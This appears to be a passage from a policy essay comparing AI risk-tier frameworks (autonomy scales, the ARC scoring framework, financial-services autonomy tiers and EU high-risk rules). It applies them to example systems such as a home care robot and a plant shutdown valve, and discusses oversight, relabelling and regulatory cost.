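- A2: give advice that a person may act on.
- A3: carry out a series of steps under supervision.
- A4: pursue a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step.
- A5: run an operation under policies that people set beforehand.

A system's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can't go above A3. Reviewers then lower the autonomy level if the risk is unacceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has C4 capability but runs at A3, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability but only gives advice, at A2, because badly sized equipment can't be fixed once it is down a well.

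Reviewers using this method keep a system's permitted autonomy below what the system is capable of, but they don't check whether that autonomy is enough for the job. They might lower the care robot from A4 to A3 because it could hurt someone. At A3, the robot could take some reversible actions without approval, such as clearing cups, but it would rely on a supervisor for everything else, and the flat doesn't have one.

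The scales also fit the shutdown valve poorly. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which describes the valve exactly. Yet their table limits C1 systems to A1, where they act only when a person calls them.

### Scores and evidence

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines autonomy and harm in a single tier. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and data sensitivity, and assigns it one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. Any score of 3, or level 5, puts the agent in the high tier. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in the medium tier. The framework also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because an agent with an average above 1 already has at least one score of 2 or 3.

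Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk features should offset one high-risk feature. With twelve dimensions, though, an agent can easily end up in the high tier. If each dimension had an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be in it. Of the seven example agents they score, four are high, three are medium and none is low. Even an autocomplete tool for programmers is medium. A system that only gives advice is high because it handles regulated data, whereas an agent that makes payments is medium.

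The draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines five autonomy tiers and avoids a single score. The tiers depend on what the agent does and on what happens when it can't continue. Agents that nobody has properly described are labeled U.

| Tier | What the agent does | When it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the work | Not applicable |
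| T1 | Helps with one action each time a person asks | The person carries on |
| T2 | Does a series of steps; a person approves each material action | The person carries on |
| T3 | Does the whole task; asks for help when unsure or at set hazards | A person takes over |
| T4 | Acts within limits that software enforces, with no approval at the time | It goes into a tested safe state and tells a person afterwards |
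| U | Unclear | Unclear |

An agent qualifies for T2 only if people consider its requests before deciding on them. If the logs show that they approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. The evidence includes how long people spend on each request and how often they edit or reject one. A company can also insert faulty requests, which it stops from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

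The rest of the agent's profile accounts for potential harm by stating where the agent works, which actions it may and may not take, and what safeguards contain it. Hsu and colleagues group actions into twelve classes, mostly by how easily people can reverse them. On that measure alone, they consider an autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They note that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human helper is unreliable.

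### Four systems under three sets of rules

The table applies the EU rules, ARC and the financial-services tiers to four systems. The last two columns are analogies, because Liu and colleagues wrote ARC for companies assessing their own agents and Hsu and colleagues wrote their tiers for banks. The EU classifications could change with the details of each product.

| System | EU rules | ARC | Financial-services tiers |
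|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum in an empty home | Probably not high-risk, since its failure rarely endangers anyone | High: nobody oversees it in real time | T4: stops when stuck |
| Care robot alone with the mother | High-risk as machinery if its learned software performs a safety function; other rules if sold as an appliance or medical device | High: acts alone, handles health data, can do irreversible things | T3 if someone reliably answers its calls; otherwise U |
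| Plant shutdown valve | With a fixed limit, probably not AI in law; a learned version that predicts dangerous pressure may be high-risk | High: nobody oversees it in real time | T4: closes, then sounds an alarm |
| Agent that fetches medical records when staff ask | Probably not high-risk, unless it helps diagnose patients or decide who gets care | High: handles regulated data | T0, with a note that the data is sensitive |

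In the EU column, a plant valve with learned software ranks as more serious than a vacuum because its failure could do more harm. The valve would probably enter the high-risk class as a safety component of pressure equipment. The utilities listed in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, such as water, gas and electricity, don't obviously include a chemical plant. Hsu and colleagues put both machines in T4 and would show the difference elsewhere in their profiles. ARC puts all four systems in its high tier, which subjects even the vacuum to outside validation and possibly approval by a company's board.

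How much autonomy a setting requires of an AI depends on who is available to help. Only the financial-services tiers give a different result when the daughter stops answering her phone, so they come closest to counting autonomy.

Profiles have their own difficulty with open-ended work, since each has to state where and for what an agent is suitable. Hsu and colleagues accept that this doesn't work for platforms where bank staff build their own agents, because one profile for a whole platform would be too broad to mean anything. They suggest instead certifying a ceiling, which is a list of actions that the software prevents every agent on the platform from taking. The maker of a care robot could similarly show that the robot can't open the medicine drawer or grip hard enough to restrain someone, without listing every situation it might face.

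### A tier with two parts

One way to apply C2 is to let the stakes determine how much evidence a maker needs and the required autonomy determine what kind of oversight the system must have.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an expected loss of a penny per action. An error that costs £5 may then happen once in 500 actions, and the maker needs about 1,500 actions without such an error to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. An error that costs £50,000 may happen only once in five million actions, so the maker needs about 15 million actions without one for the same confidence. A thousand robots each performing 200 actions a day would take 75 days to reach that number.

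Error rates don't show who will be there when an error happens. The medical-record agent and the care robot could both lead to someone getting the wrong tablets. A nurse reads what the record agent fetches, so the hospital can rely on her to check it if she has time. The care robot is alone with a woman who may not notice a mistake, so its maker has to rely on a locked dispenser and a phone line that somebody answers. If a regulator looked only at the stakes and required human approval for both, the woman's daughter would be approving the robot's actions from a meeting, where she couldn't check the tablets.

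Risk tiers can usefully count autonomy before a product goes on sale, when nobody knows its total expected harm but the regulator can usually find out whether a person will be watching. If the regulator knew the total, adding autonomy would count it twice, because the total would already include the extra harm an unwatched robot does when nobody catches its errors. After a few years of accident records, autonomy might add little to the estimate of harm, but it would still determine which safeguards can work.

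The two-part tier would matter most for a care robot that falls outside the high-risk class because its typical error is a broken cup. Its maker could face duties that cost little, such as keeping a log, reporting injuries and sending each update to 1% of homes first. If a faulty update would cause one error in each of a million homes, sending it to 1% first would limit the errors to 10,000, provided that the maker noticed the fault before updating the rest.

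### Measuring what a job requires

Cihon and colleagues found that autonomy is hard to measure even from a system's code. Required autonomy is harder still to measure, because it also depends on how much time someone has to help the robot.

A regulator therefore can't assign one figure to the robot. It could require the maker to state how much supervision the robot needs, such as someone who can answer within two minutes and spend 12 minutes an afternoon on it. Testers could then check that the robot does its job with only that much help. The daughter would know before buying the robot whether she could provide that help.

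Checking that people read what they approve would be harder in a home than in a bank. If a bank slips in 20 wrong proposals and a reviewer catches 18, the reviewer's true catch rate could be from about 68% to 99%, so the bank would want to run more tests. The daughter has time for three calls an afternoon. Twenty tests, one a day, would take up a third of those calls for nearly three weeks, and she might reasonably be annoyed to leave a meeting for a fake question.

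### Relabelling and cost

If duties depend on a label, some developers will choose the label with the fewest duties. They might sell a care robot as a tidying appliance or add approval requests that nobody reads. EU law partly guards against this by treating software as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if the maker describes it as a convenience. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* adds that a developer can't avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into modules. Hsu and colleagues' logs would reveal approvals given without review. But the logs would be harder to check in homes than in banks, because banks have staff who can examine them and few families would want an inspector reading theirs.

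A badly designed tier could also make products worse. If less autonomy meant lighter regulatory duties, a robot's maker might have it ask about every cup of tea. The robot would then be in a lower tier but of no use to the daughter. The tier should depend on what the job requires, so that makers can't lower it by adding unnecessary questions.

The duties could also keep useful products off the market. An outside assessment that costs £2 million would add £2 to the price of each robot if the company sells a million, but £2,000 if it sells a thousand. A small company making robots for people with dementia might give up. Liu and colleagues reply that strict rules encourage better innovation in the long run, but they offer no data. The European Union said it postponed its own high-risk duties partly because the burden was heavier than expected.

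By the earlier figures, keeping the robots out for a year would lead to about 68 more serious accidents among 1,000 women who spend their afternoons alone. But if the robots were much more error-prone, waiting might lead to almost no extra accidents. A regulator needs evidence to know which is true, so some delay may be worthwhile even for a product that turns out to be good.

### When "required" becomes "permitted"

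A robot's need to act alone in order to look after someone doesn't oblige a regulator to allow it, just as an operation's need for a surgeon is no reason to let a hospital porter perform it. But if risk tiers counted required autonomy, companies could use that need to argue that regulators must let their robots act alone.

A company could also define the job more broadly than necessary. A robot sold as providing complete care needs far more autonomy than one that gives reminders, as Robbie does in the Marquis flat, and the reminders may provide much of the benefit. The regulator should ask what each added task achieves that simpler devices don't. Preventing accidents that a pill dispenser or a fall pendant would have prevented anyway doesn't justify giving the robot more autonomy.

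Zheng and colleagues begin with what a system can do and then lower its permissions until the risk is acceptable. A regulator could then compare the permitted level of autonomy with what the job requires. If the level is too low, the maker would have to supply a person, offer a smaller job or not sell the robot for that purpose. The regulator could refuse a robot because the job requires more autonomy than is permitted, but could never widen the permission for that reason. For a woman who might set off to catch a bus in January, the regulator could allow the robot only with a staffed phone line and someone close enough to reach her in time.
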